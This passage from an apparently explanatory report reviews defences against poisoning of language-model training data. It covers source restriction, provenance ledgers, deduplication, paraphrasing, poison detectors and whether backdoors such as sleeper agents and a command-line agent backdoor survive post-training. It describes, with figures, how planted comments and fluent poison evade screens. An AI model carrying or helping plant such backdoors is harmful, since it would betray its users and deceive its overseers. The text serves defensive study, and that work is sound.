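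The loss in model quality is harder to estimate. Carlini and colleagues cite the Falcon RefinedWeb paper's finding that filtered web text alone outperformed curated corpora, and evidence that noisy training data can make a model better at handling unfamiliar inputs. Both findings suggest that a developer who avoided the open web would lose performance as well as data. Neither isolates the effect of an allow-list, though, because the curated corpora were not chosen to keep attackers out. A fair test would compare two models that differed only in how strictly their developers had selected sources.

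Restricting sources would also harm some groups more than others. Carlini and colleagues quote a warning by Abeba Birhane and others that filters are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences", and a list of approved publishers could do the same. The problem would be especially difficult for languages with little text online. Graf and colleagues note that an attacker can more easily fill a large share of the available text in such a language, so developers have more reason to restrict their sources even though they have little text to begin with.

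Selecting data sources is far more practical for post-training and fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. NCSC-NZ describes avoiding unknown sources as a simple but effective way to reduce the risk of poisoned data, and a company that fine-tunes on a few thousand examples can probably follow that advice.

### Treating strangers' text differently

Graf and colleagues propose three ways to keep the web crawl but handle its riskiest parts more carefully. They didn't test any of these proposals, but their measurements give some idea of each one's drawbacks.

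One option is to separate visitors' comments from the rest of the page during text extraction. Current filters score only whole pages, but developers could then delete the comments or filter them separately. Few crawled pages have comments, so even deleting them all would remove little text. Developers would need to be careful with forums and question-and-answer sites, where visitors' posts are the main content. Separating comments also wouldn't stop poison in the body of a page, which attackers can write freely on their own websites.

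Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept posts from people without an account, or flagging them for further checks. Such pages make up only about 0.8% of the crawl (23% of the 3.4% that have comments), so a laboratory could drop them all without losing much data. If it instead sampled them at a tenth of the normal rate, an attacker using them would need about 65,000 comments, rather than 6,500, to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. The attacker could also turn to the other 77% of pages with comments, where posting may require an account. Registration slows down an automated script but doesn't necessarily stop it.

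The last proposal is to compare successive crawls of the same page and treat the page as riskier if new comments have appeared. Most new comments are honest, so this would work better for choosing which pages to examine than for choosing which to delete. It can't assess a page that the crawler has never visited. If the developer doesn't keep a record of flagged text, a patient attacker might also escape detection, because a comment counts as new only in the first crawl that captures it.

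Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and checking for repetitive comments. Many pages with comments run on a few platforms such as WordPress, so changes there would reach a large part of the web. But a laboratory can't make those changes, and website owners have little reason to consider how comments on their sites affect someone else's model.

For crawled data, the NSA instead recommends looking for agreement between sources. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This may work for captions, but it would discard most prose, which appears in only one place. Agreement is also easy to fake for anyone who can post the same claim on thousands of other people's pages, as Graf and colleagues' attacker does. The NSA advises organisations that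 lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data until a better system of trust exists. A company that only fine-tunes models can follow this advice, but a laboratory that pretrains on the web would have to give up most of its data.

### Keeping records

Some poison will get past all of these checks, and a developer who finds it later needs to know where it came from and which models it reached. The NSA recommends a ledger where people can add entries but can't alter or remove them without leaving evidence. The original data carries a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Whoever changes a piece of data signs the new version, and even a resized picture gets a new entry noting the change. The developer verifies the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the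 data. The NSA applies the same rule to fine-tuning data, human ratings and anything else that affects a model's weights.

A ledger like this protects the data from tampering after collection, whether by an intruder or an employee. It doesn't prevent a contractor from writing poisoned examples and signing them in the normal way. If the poisoning is discovered later, the developer can use the ledger to list everything else that person supplied, and some repair methods need such a list. A developer could also use the signatures to limit how many examples any one person contributes. The limit would have to be low, because Souly and colleagues estimate that about 30 poisoned examples can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning.

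Records can also be attached to the data. A content credential, for example, is signed information that shows who made an image or other file and how they edited it. The NSA recommends using these credentials to track origins, but notes that they can't establish whether the content is true.

For finished systems, NCSC-NZ recommends an AI bill of materials, a list of the system's components. It advises organisations to require one from suppliers, to maintain their own, and to prefer models whose lists name the models' training data sources and known limitations. It refers readers to CycloneDX, a format with a version for machine learning, but describes AI bills of materials as still emerging. If a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with good lists can quickly find which of its models used it. This is reliable only if the lists identify the exact version of the dataset, for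 instance by its hash, because the same name may cover both clean and poisoned releases. The company also depends on suppliers to fill in their lists accurately.

Many models lack much simpler documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a large study of Hugging Face by Liang and others. The study found that only 44.2% of the models had a model card, the page where a developer describes a model and how they made it. The cards differed widely in structure and content.

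### The EU's training-data summaries

The EU's AI Act now requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. The provider must name the main public datasets and describe any licensed data, data from users and text written by other models. For web data, the provider must say which crawlers it used and when, and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small firms can list the top 5% or the top 1,000.

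The European Commission designed the summaries mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and they show little about poisoning. An attacker's website, or a lapsed domain that hosts a few thousand images, would probably fall among the 90% of domains that providers don't have to list. The summary also wouldn't show whether an attacker had left comments on a listed site. Providers give the amount of data only in very broad ranges and don't have to reveal the exact mix. They don't have to include hashes either, so a reader can't tell which version of a public dataset they used. The list of named datasets is probably the most useful part for a defender, because it would at least show which models to investigate if one of those datasets turned out to be compromised. A company that modifies someone else's model has to name the original but only has to describe the data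 it added.

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and had found only five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared in July 2025. The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office was not due to begin enforcing it until August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 for older models. The January count therefore shows what companies did before they could be fined. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which may have persuaded some providers to publish since. Even when enforcing the duty, the AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the form properly, not whether particular content went into the model.

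Graf and colleagues warn that detailed disclosure is also risky, because fully open projects such as Olmo let attackers see exactly which sources and filters to expect. How much this helps an attacker is uncertain, since the researchers gained little when they tried tuning comments to the published filters. The same openness allowed them to measure the risk.

### Datasets and models from other people

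Provenance controls should work best when a company downloads a dataset or checkpoint, because it can identify the supplier and the exact file. The need for these controls is also growing. Minnich and colleagues show how attackers can hijack coding agents through post-training materials. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint white paper on the risks of models with downloadable weights. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents the white paper as a shared classification of those risks, with tests and controls for companies.

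The two sets of official guidance recommend overlapping checks, each of which deals with a different problem.

| Check | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature on the file | Changes made between the publisher and the user | Poison that was there when the publisher signed |
| Register of approved versions | An unexamined update or replacement | Poison in the approved version |
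| File format that holds only weights | Code that runs when someone loads the model | Backdoors in the weights |
| Quarantine and automated tests | Known malware and obvious defects | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the tests |
| Supplier's certificate | Data that the supplier knows is compromised | Poison that the supplier has not found |
| Contract with audit rights | Careless handling, if someone carries out the audit | Poison that leaves no trace in the supplier's records |

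A signature is stronger than a hash alone. Someone who breaks into a download page can replace both the file and its hash, but can't sign the new file without the publisher's secret key. The NSA recommends signature methods that would withstand an attack by a quantum computer. Either kind of signature identifies the publisher, but the user must still decide whether to trust them. This matters on open repositories, where the publisher may be a stranger who adapted somebody else's model.

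Version pinning means using one exact release and refusing automatic updates. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to keep a register of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to repeat the process for each new version. Pinning protects a company if its supplier is compromised later, but it also delays corrected versions until someone has tested them. The software that loads the model also has to check that it received the approved file, as the coding agents showed.

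Malicious code and backdoors need different checks. Some common file formats can contain code that runs as soon as a user opens the model, and NCSC-NZ cites research from 2025 which found that infected files still reached popular sharing sites without being flagged. A format that stores only weights prevents this kind of attack and, according to NCSC-NZ, rarely has significant drawbacks, but it doesn't protect against backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model has learned a conditional instruction and doesn't need to execute malicious code, so a malware scanner can't detect the backdoor.

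Even good records of the training data can't rule out poisoning, because an attacker can change the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent a hidden harmful behaviour. The bill of materials for such a model could still describe its data completely and accurately. Checking the file against the original developer's hash would reveal the edit if the file were presented as an exact copy of the original. If the edited model is openly an adaptation, its hash should differ from the original's anyway, so a mismatch wouldn't reveal the tampering.

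In principle, a user could avoid trusting the publisher by rebuilding the model from its components and comparing the result with the published one. NCSC-NZ recommends this for models whose developers release the components and build instructions. It may be reasonable for a small classifier, but rebuilding a language model would require the full training data and the money to train again, and would reproduce any poison in the data.

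Buyers must then rely on the supplier's word, and the NSA suggests they ask for a formal certificate stating that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier who has never looked for poison can sign it truthfully. The NSA also asks developers to describe their filtering and provide test results, which is more useful. NCSC-NZ adds that buyers should identify a supplier's subcontractors, require prompt reports of security incidents, and write audit rights into the contract. Buyers could apply the same terms to firms that supply people to write or rate training examples, since they may not otherwise know who did the work.

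### How reliable the official advice is

Both documents are aimed mostly at organisations that use or build AI systems in their ordinary work, and much of their advice is sound computer security that would be worthwhile even without the threat of poisoning. They contain little evidence about how much poisoning the controls prevent. The NSA's figures for web datasets, such as the 6.5% of Wikipedia, come from Carlini and colleagues' work on the attacks, and the agency gives no comparable measurements for the defences. NCSC-NZ says that prevention is often more effective than detection for risks to data, which is plausible, but it offers no comparison to support this.

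Some of the advice is also outdated. In May 2025 the NSA recommended adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model would forget them. Souly and colleagues' results, published later that year, contradict this for backdoors, so a developer who followed the advice could spend a great deal on extra data for almost no protection. NCSC-NZ's 2026 list of measures for training data doesn't include adding clean data for this purpose. The NSA also suggests that a sudden change in a model's performance is more likely to indicate an attack, while a gradual one is more likely to come from ordinary changes in the data. This distinction may help developers detect crude sabotage, but it doesn't help them detect backdoors.

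NCSC-NZ also states that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, and cites the 2025 guidance as confirmation. That guidance explains how such attacks work and calls them a viable threat, but it doesn't identify an incident, so it supports the claim less strongly than the word "confirmed" implies.

The NSA says that developers of large models must make every effort to filter out malicious data, but that prescribing precise methods for doing so at the scale of the web is currently impractical. It calls the task a "best-effort endeavor".

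## Screening the content of training data

Provenance controls leave most of the open web unchecked, so a developer who trains on crawled text has to screen the text itself for poison. Large pipelines already include deduplication, and researchers have built detectors specifically for poison. Whether a screen is good enough depends on the number of poisoned records in the incoming data and the minimum number needed to do harm.

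### How much a screen has to catch

Suppose that $N$ poisoned records reach a screen and that $T$ are enough to plant the behaviour. A screen with recall $r$ lets $N(1-r)$ of them through, which is fewer than $T$ only if

$$r > 1 - \frac{T}{N}$$

In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. If a dataset arrives with 10,000 poisoned documents, a filter must catch more than 97.5% of them to leave fewer than 250. A cautious developer could aim to leave fewer than 100, which requires catching more than 99%.

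An attacker can respond to a better screen by planting more poison. If 250 poisoned records are enough to compromise a model and the attacker plants 100,000, the screen must catch 99.75% of them. But even an imperfect screen makes the attack harder. On the earlier estimates for planted comments, an attacker needs about 6,500 comments to get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus with no extra screen, and about 260,000 with one that catches 97.5% of poisoned pages.

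A screen also flags some clean documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models on about 410 million web documents, containing 500 billion tokens. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of a corpus that size, it would flag about 20.5 million clean documents, or roughly 25 billion tokens. Even if it also caught 9,750 of 10,000 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 2,100 would be poisoned. Nobody could review all the flagged documents by hand, so the developer would have to delete them all, including the clean ones.

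Losing a random 5% of web text would probably do little harm, but a detector's mistakes are unlikely to be random. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for multimodal training data, warns that removing data at different rates from different sources could change the make-up of the corpus.

### Deduplication

Developers remove duplicates because repeated text wastes computing power and makes a model more likely to memorise it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent pipeline that first hashes each document and keeps one per hash. This removes only exact copies, so the next stage uses a method called MinHash to find near-copies.

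MinHash treats a document as the set of all its overlapping runs of, say, 13 words. The similarity of two documents with sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Calculating this for every pair of documents in a web corpus would take far too long, so the software gives each document a short signature. It applies several hundred hash functions, each of which turns every run in the document into a number, and keeps only the smallest number from each function. For each function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals $J$, so the proportion of matching numbers estimates their similarity.

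The software then puts documents with partly matching signatures into the same bucket. It compares only documents that share a bucket (*FOLD*, 2026) and, if two are similar enough, deletes one. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives one set of typical settings: 450 hash functions, runs of 13 and a similarity threshold of 0.8. Beam's developers added a third stage that checks most candidate pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other.

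Deduplication works well against plain repetition. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced about a tenth as much training text from memory as models trained on the original text. An attacker who put the same page on 250 websites would probably end up with one copy in the corpus.

Document-level deduplication can miss identical comments planted on other people's pages. If the same 38-word comment appears on two unrelated 1,000-word pages, the pages share only the 26 runs of 13 words inside the comment, out of about 1,950 different runs. Their similarity is about 0.013, so a threshold of 0.8 won't catch them. This probably explains why Graf and colleagues found that adding a document-level deduplication filter did not change how many planted comments survived.

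A developer could instead look for repeated passages within documents. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a method that deletes any string of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. It could catch longer comments copied word for word, but Graf and colleagues' comments were only about 50 tokens long, and changing one word in the middle would leave two pieces too short to match. MinHash would do little better, even if a developer applied it to each comment separately. Changing a word in the middle of a 38-word comment breaks 13 of its 26 runs and reduces its similarity to the original to one third. Graf and colleagues also point out that an attacker can have a language model write large numbers of different comments.

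Varied copies may also be nearly as useful to the attacker as exact ones. *Merlin* (2026) cites a finding from *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) that near-copies add to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies. That finding concerns memorised text, and a backdoor might respond differently. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that near-copies just beyond the similarity threshold were easy to find in one deduplicated corpus. A developer could lower the threshold, but would then delete more legitimate documents that happen to resemble each other.

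### Rewriting the text

Some developers use a language model to rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed all the quality filters. They used more than 250 pages for each kind and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of the pages, and text that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase should keep the meaning. The fourth kind of poison paired a trigger with harmful answers. The answers survived in 70.0% of pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Most pages that kept the answers would therefore have taught a model the harmful behaviour without the trigger meant to hide it, which might make the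 behaviour easier to find in ordinary testing. The other triggers the researchers tried survived at about the same rate or a lower one.

Rewriting would be a strong defence against the gibberish attack. For 250 poisoned pages to remain after rewriting, the attacker would need to start with about 21,000, which would take roughly 540,000 comments instead of 6,500. An attacker spreading a claim would need only about 50% more than without rewriting.

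The protection depends on the developer discarding the original pages, because training on both versions would put the poison back. Rewriting also takes a lot of compute, since a model has to generate the whole corpus again.

The developer must also trust the model that does the rewriting. A model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's preferences even when the text is unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether this happens with faithful paraphrases. Training a model on paraphrases written by a model with a preference for dolphins increased the trained model's own preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. The increase was still 18.1 points when the paraphrased text contradicted the preference. Most of the evidence comes from cases where both models are copies of the same one, so a developer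 could reduce this risk by using a rewriter from a different model family.

### Filtering out a whole subject

Content screening has worked well when a developer knew which subject to remove. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had already selected, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A fast text search passed every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then examined the rest. A stricter version removed everything the search had flagged, 8.42% of the documents.

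The blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents in a labelled test set, and between 44% and 58% of the documents it flagged were about the unwanted subject. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On a fill-in test of the unwanted knowledge, the model trained with the strictest filter scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing, while an unfiltered model scored 36.3%. Average scores on general benchmarks barely changed, at 55.5% and 56.1%.

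O'Brien and colleagues put the computation for the two-stage filter at 0.83% of that used in training, but its share of machine time was larger. The filtering run occupied 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, which is about 18% of the roughly 15,600 needed to train one model. However, cheaper machines could have done the text search, and a developer can reuse the filtered corpus.

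Disguised poison is much harder to find than text about viruses, partly because virologists don't disguise their subject. O'Brien and colleagues could collect thousands of examples and identify the remaining documents by their technical vocabulary. A developer looking for a backdoor has no examples and doesn't know what subject the poisoned documents cover.

Missed documents also matter less when a filter is meant to remove a body of knowledge than when it is meant to remove poison. A model trained on only 2% of the documents about a large subject may see too little to learn it well, but a filter that misses 2% of 100,000 poisoned records leaves 2,000, eight times the number that planted the gibberish backdoor.

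O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any special knowledge. If they are right, filtering should work better against an arbitrary backdoor, which a model can learn only from the planted documents, than against a bias towards a brand.

### Detectors designed for poison

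If the subject is unknown, a detector has to look for some other difference between poisoned and clean records. The simplest method is to count how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one, then flag records containing words that are unusually common in the suspect dataset. This makes a trigger stand out if it appears in hundreds of records and almost nowhere else.

Two older methods, both published in 2018, use a model's internal representation of each record, which is a long list of numbers. Activation clustering sorts these representations into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. Spectral signatures looks for the direction in which the representations vary most. If $x_i$ is the representation of record $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average and $v$ is that direction, the record's score is

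$$s_i = \big((x_i - \bar{x}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer removes the records with the highest scores. This relies on poisoned records sharing a feature that clean ones lack, which shifts them away from the average in the same direction.

Finally, a developer can use a language model as a judge to flag records that look suspicious. A judge can detect suspicious meaning as well as unusual words, but the developer must either specify what to look for or leave the model to infer it.

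*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) first tested some of these detectors on older attacks. A word-frequency detector and a judge each caught every poisoned record in a standard backdoor dataset. On four other datasets, a judge given a description of the attack caught every poisoned record and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of clean records. The word-frequency detector caught every poisoned record in one of these four datasets and none in another.

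The researchers then tested the detectors on their own poison, which they placed in a fine-tuning dataset of brief, ordinary-looking answers. None of the answers openly praised the attacker's chosen subject (the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin), but models trained on them came to favour it. To measure the attack's success, they asked each model roughly 50 questions about its favourite things and counted how often it named the subject. Models trained on clean versions of the data almost never named it.

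The table gives the range of detection rates across the four subjects and the average attack success rate for two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Defence | Poisoned records flagged | Average attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% of records at random | – | 58% |
| Word frequencies, compared with ordinary data | 4.1% to 5.1% | 59% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean version of the same data | 4.3% to 5.4% | 60% |
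| Judge with no description of the attack | 0.1% to 1.2% | 57% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 1.4% to 5.8% | 51% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | – | 36% |

The detectors performed little better than chance. The word-frequency check wrongly flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, close to its detection rate on the poisoned ones. Without a description, the judge flagged 7.8% of the clean dataset, a far higher share than it flagged of the poisoned records. Even with a full description, including the attacker's subject, the judge missed at least 94% of the poisoned records.

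Paraphrasing reduced average attack success by more than a third, which is a larger benefit than the "marginal" one Draganov and colleagues describe. For one combination of model and subject, the rate fell from 78% to 24%, but for another it rose from 36% to 52%, so a developer couldn't rely on paraphrasing alone.

### What a fully poisoned dataset can show

Activation clustering and spectral signatures also failed. GPT-4.1 Mini still named the attacker's subject between 30% and 78% of the time after the data was filtered with either method. This is limited evidence against the methods, because they look for a poisoned minority that differs from a clean majority, and every record in these datasets was poisoned. The researchers also took their representations from a general-purpose text model, whereas the original methods use the model trained on the poisoned data, which has had a chance to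 learn the backdoor.

These objections don't explain why the informed judge failed, since it had a description of the attack to compare records with. They also don't explain the results of a classifier that the researchers trained on real examples of clean and poisoned records. The classifier sorted records into five groups, one clean and one for each subject, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three subjects.

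Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which half of the 50,000 records were clean. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing, so the judge also failed when only part of the data was poisoned.

The attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned records, not their number. In a smaller experiment, 2,000 poisoned records mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, and both mixtures were 40% poisoned. The recall formula above doesn't apply here, because deleting 6% of a fully poisoned dataset leaves the rest fully poisoned. Someone who can only slip a few hundred records into a large dataset would probably achieve little. The danger comes mainly from a supplier who provides most of a fine-tuning dataset, and a company could reduce it by mixing data from several suppliers. Adding clean data might help against this attack,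 although it does little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should also test the finished model. They didn't check whether human reviewers could spot patterns that the judges missed.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar results for a different attack. It tested three anomaly detectors and a model judge on poisoned examples in a fine-tuning dataset, and most configurations found none of them. The best configuration still missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged records that are actually poisoned, and a perfect detector scores 1.

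Quality filters cannot replace screening for poison, because poisoned examples can be well written. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* (2026) notes that earlier poisoning researchers mostly assumed that planted examples would reach the training set, without testing whether quality filters would remove them.

### Poison that never shows the behaviour

Searching training data for examples of a known danger can fail to detect poisoning, even in pretraining. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. They instead planted text that changed the model's weights in much the same way as the secret text would have. Less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned, and general benchmark scores didn't noticeably fall.

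The researchers wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, so they used a fairly lenient test. They checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's 20 most likely predictions, not whether the model would write the response. The largest model passed far more often than chance would explain. An attacker who wanted the model to write the response might need to poison more data.

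This poison was also easy to find, because it read as nonsense. A standard quality classifier rated every poisoned sample as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model predicts poorly, would also work. They give an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison but no figure for ordinary text, so it's hard to tell how many clean documents the filter would remove. The classifier result is more convincing, but it applies only to this version of the attack, in which the researchers did not try to write natural prose.

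Draganov and colleagues' poisoned records were fluent and did not contain the unwanted behaviour, but they had to make up a large share of a fine-tuning dataset. Both experiments show that a developer can't assume a dataset is clean just because a search for the unwanted behaviour finds nothing. Neither shows that an outsider could plant a complex behaviour with a few fluent, indirect records on the web.

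### Newer detectors

Some detectors from 2026 avoid judging free-form text by working in a narrower field. *SafeTune* (2026) screens code that describes computer chips. It turns each sample into a graph of how data moves through the circuit, and a classifier estimates the probability that the graph contains a malicious addition. This is possible because the code, unlike an ordinary answer to a question, has a structure that software can analyse.

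TraceGuard screens datasets that combine media such as images and text. It looks for poison by comparing how several measurements rank the same records. Its developers tested it against attackers who adapt to the detector and on datasets with no poison. Any model developer should ask for both tests before adopting a detector. TraceGuard's developers acknowledge that some attacks still get through.

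Data attribution screens records by their effect on the model instead of their content, estimating how much each one pushed the model towards a particular behaviour. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on lists of numbers that secretly passed on a preference for an animal. In one model, training on just the 30% of records that the best method ranked highest reproduced the full preference for dogs. The ranking was less accurate for elephants. In Olmo-3-7B, ranking whole records barely helped except for dogs. Ignoring selected tokens during training generally worked better than deleting whole records, perhaps because the signal is concentrated in a few tokens scattered across many records.

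Attribution also requires a developer to know which behaviour to investigate, so it is more useful after someone has noticed a problem than as a routine screen. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, offer a method that doesn't need this knowledge. A developer who has several datasets written by the same model, and suspects that the model has an unwanted trait, fine-tunes a separate copy of a base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. The skills learned should differ between datasets, but a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time.

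If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, the method estimates the direction of the trait as

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the directions in which the datasets differ and keeps the direction they share. The developer then pushes the model's weights further in that shared direction and reads the model's answers. In Egan and colleagues' experiments with animal preferences, the modified model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

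The formula always gives some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The method also needs several trial fine-tuning runs and doesn't identify individual poisoned records. The experiments used copies of the same model to write the data and to learn from it. Draganov and colleagues' attack works between different model families, so the method would need testing in that setting. The method would be most useful to a company that buys training data written by someone else's model, because it could show that the company should reject the supplier.

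## Whether later training on clean data removes a backdoor

Some poisoned records will get past any screen, but a pretrained model still goes through post-training before anyone uses it. Developers usually vet post-training data closely, and training on it might overwrite what the model learned from the poisoned records, without a separate repair step.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model by example, preference training by comparison and reinforcement learning by reward. None of them targets a backdoor, and clean data hardly ever contains the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse when clean training should weaken a backdoor anyway. Let $L_{b}$ measure how far the model is from the attacker's behaviour when the trigger is present, so that a low value means a strong backdoor, and let $L_{c}$ be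 its error on clean examples. One small step of clean training, of size $\eta$, changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and to a first approximation

$$L_{b}(\theta') \approx L_{b}(\theta) - \eta \, \nabla L_{b}(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{c}(\theta)$$

The step weakens the backdoor only if the product at the end is negative, which happens when the clean examples and the backdoor pull the weights in opposite directions. If the two are mostly unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor can survive a lot of clean training. The outcome depends on what the model learns from the clean data, which may be why clean training has removed backdoors in some experiments but not in others.

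### The first experiments

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and others published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then gave the models safety training. One backdoor made the model write insecure code. According to Zhan and colleagues, it stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration the insecure code became slightly more frequent, which could have been noise or a sign that the model was getting better at the task.

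Hubinger's team had trained its models on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining and just before safety training. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that access. In October 2024 they tested poisoning during pretraining instead, when outsiders can more plausibly insert data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then put them through clean fine-tuning and preference training.

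Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. A small difference would meet this standard, but the gibberish backdoor had a large effect, with some models producing gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger. It persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. A backdoor that made the model reveal its instructions also persisted, as did planted preferences and false facts. The fourth attack, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not leave the poisoned models less safe than clean ones after post-training. They still reacted to the trigger, often with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had only 5% of the usual training, weren't capable enough to learn to comply properly.

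### A command that survives

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues studied an attacker with a more dangerous goal. They built the command-line agents described earlier on the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and pretrained each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text with 0.1% poison. They then post-trained the agents on clean data, using fine-tuning on about 140,000 examples (roughly half of them command-line tasks), preference training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

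The trigger for the strongest attack was a kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, the attack success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. A second trigger, a rare string that an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, had a final success rate of 10.5% in the largest model. All these rates are averages over three training runs that differed only in random seed.

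The two later stages had little effect, but they were also small. Based on the running times Hu and colleagues report for the largest model, all of post-training used about 6% as much processor time as pretraining, and preference training took only 25 minutes. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, post-training took closer to a fifth of pretraining's processor time. A longer post-training schedule might remove more of the backdoor.

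Hu and colleagues also had no good measurement of the backdoor from before fine-tuning, so their final rates show that a backdoor can reach the finished agent, but not how much of it fine-tuning removed. Their agent tests use a chat format that the pretrained models hadn't yet learned. Before fine-tuning, the largest model's rate averaged 30.2% and ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs. Fine-tuning taught the model the format, which made the backdoor visible in the tests.

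### One success in 32 tries

These rates again allow 32 tries at each prompt. If the chance on a single try is $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

With $p$ at 1%, the formula gives 27.5%. The measure can therefore make a rare behaviour look common, so the single-try rates, which Hu and colleagues give in an appendix, are useful too. The last column of the table applies the formula to the average single-try rate.

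| Model and trigger | Single try | At least once in 32 tries | Formula applied to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, file path | 0.7% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 10.9% | 51.9% | 98% |
| 4 billion, file path | 50.9% | 92.7% | Nearly 100% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 1.8% | 10.5% | 44% |

The measured figures are well below those in the last column because the chance varies between prompts and training runs. With the rare string, the agent must have produced the command repeatedly on some prompts and never on most of the others, so extra tries help the attacker less than the formula implies.

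The single-try rates still rise steeply with model size when the trigger is a file path. The largest model's rate is about 70 times the smallest's on a single try but only 7 times in 32 tries, so the 32-try measure understates the trend. However, the rates varied a lot between runs, especially for the middle model, which ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% in 32 tries. The largest ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%.

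The lowest dose that affected the largest model was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus. At that dose, the 32-try rate of 1.4% corresponds to 0.07% on a single try, or about one answer in 1,400. Because that figure comes from one run, it is better treated as close to zero than used to estimate how the rate changes with dose.

### A preference that mostly fades

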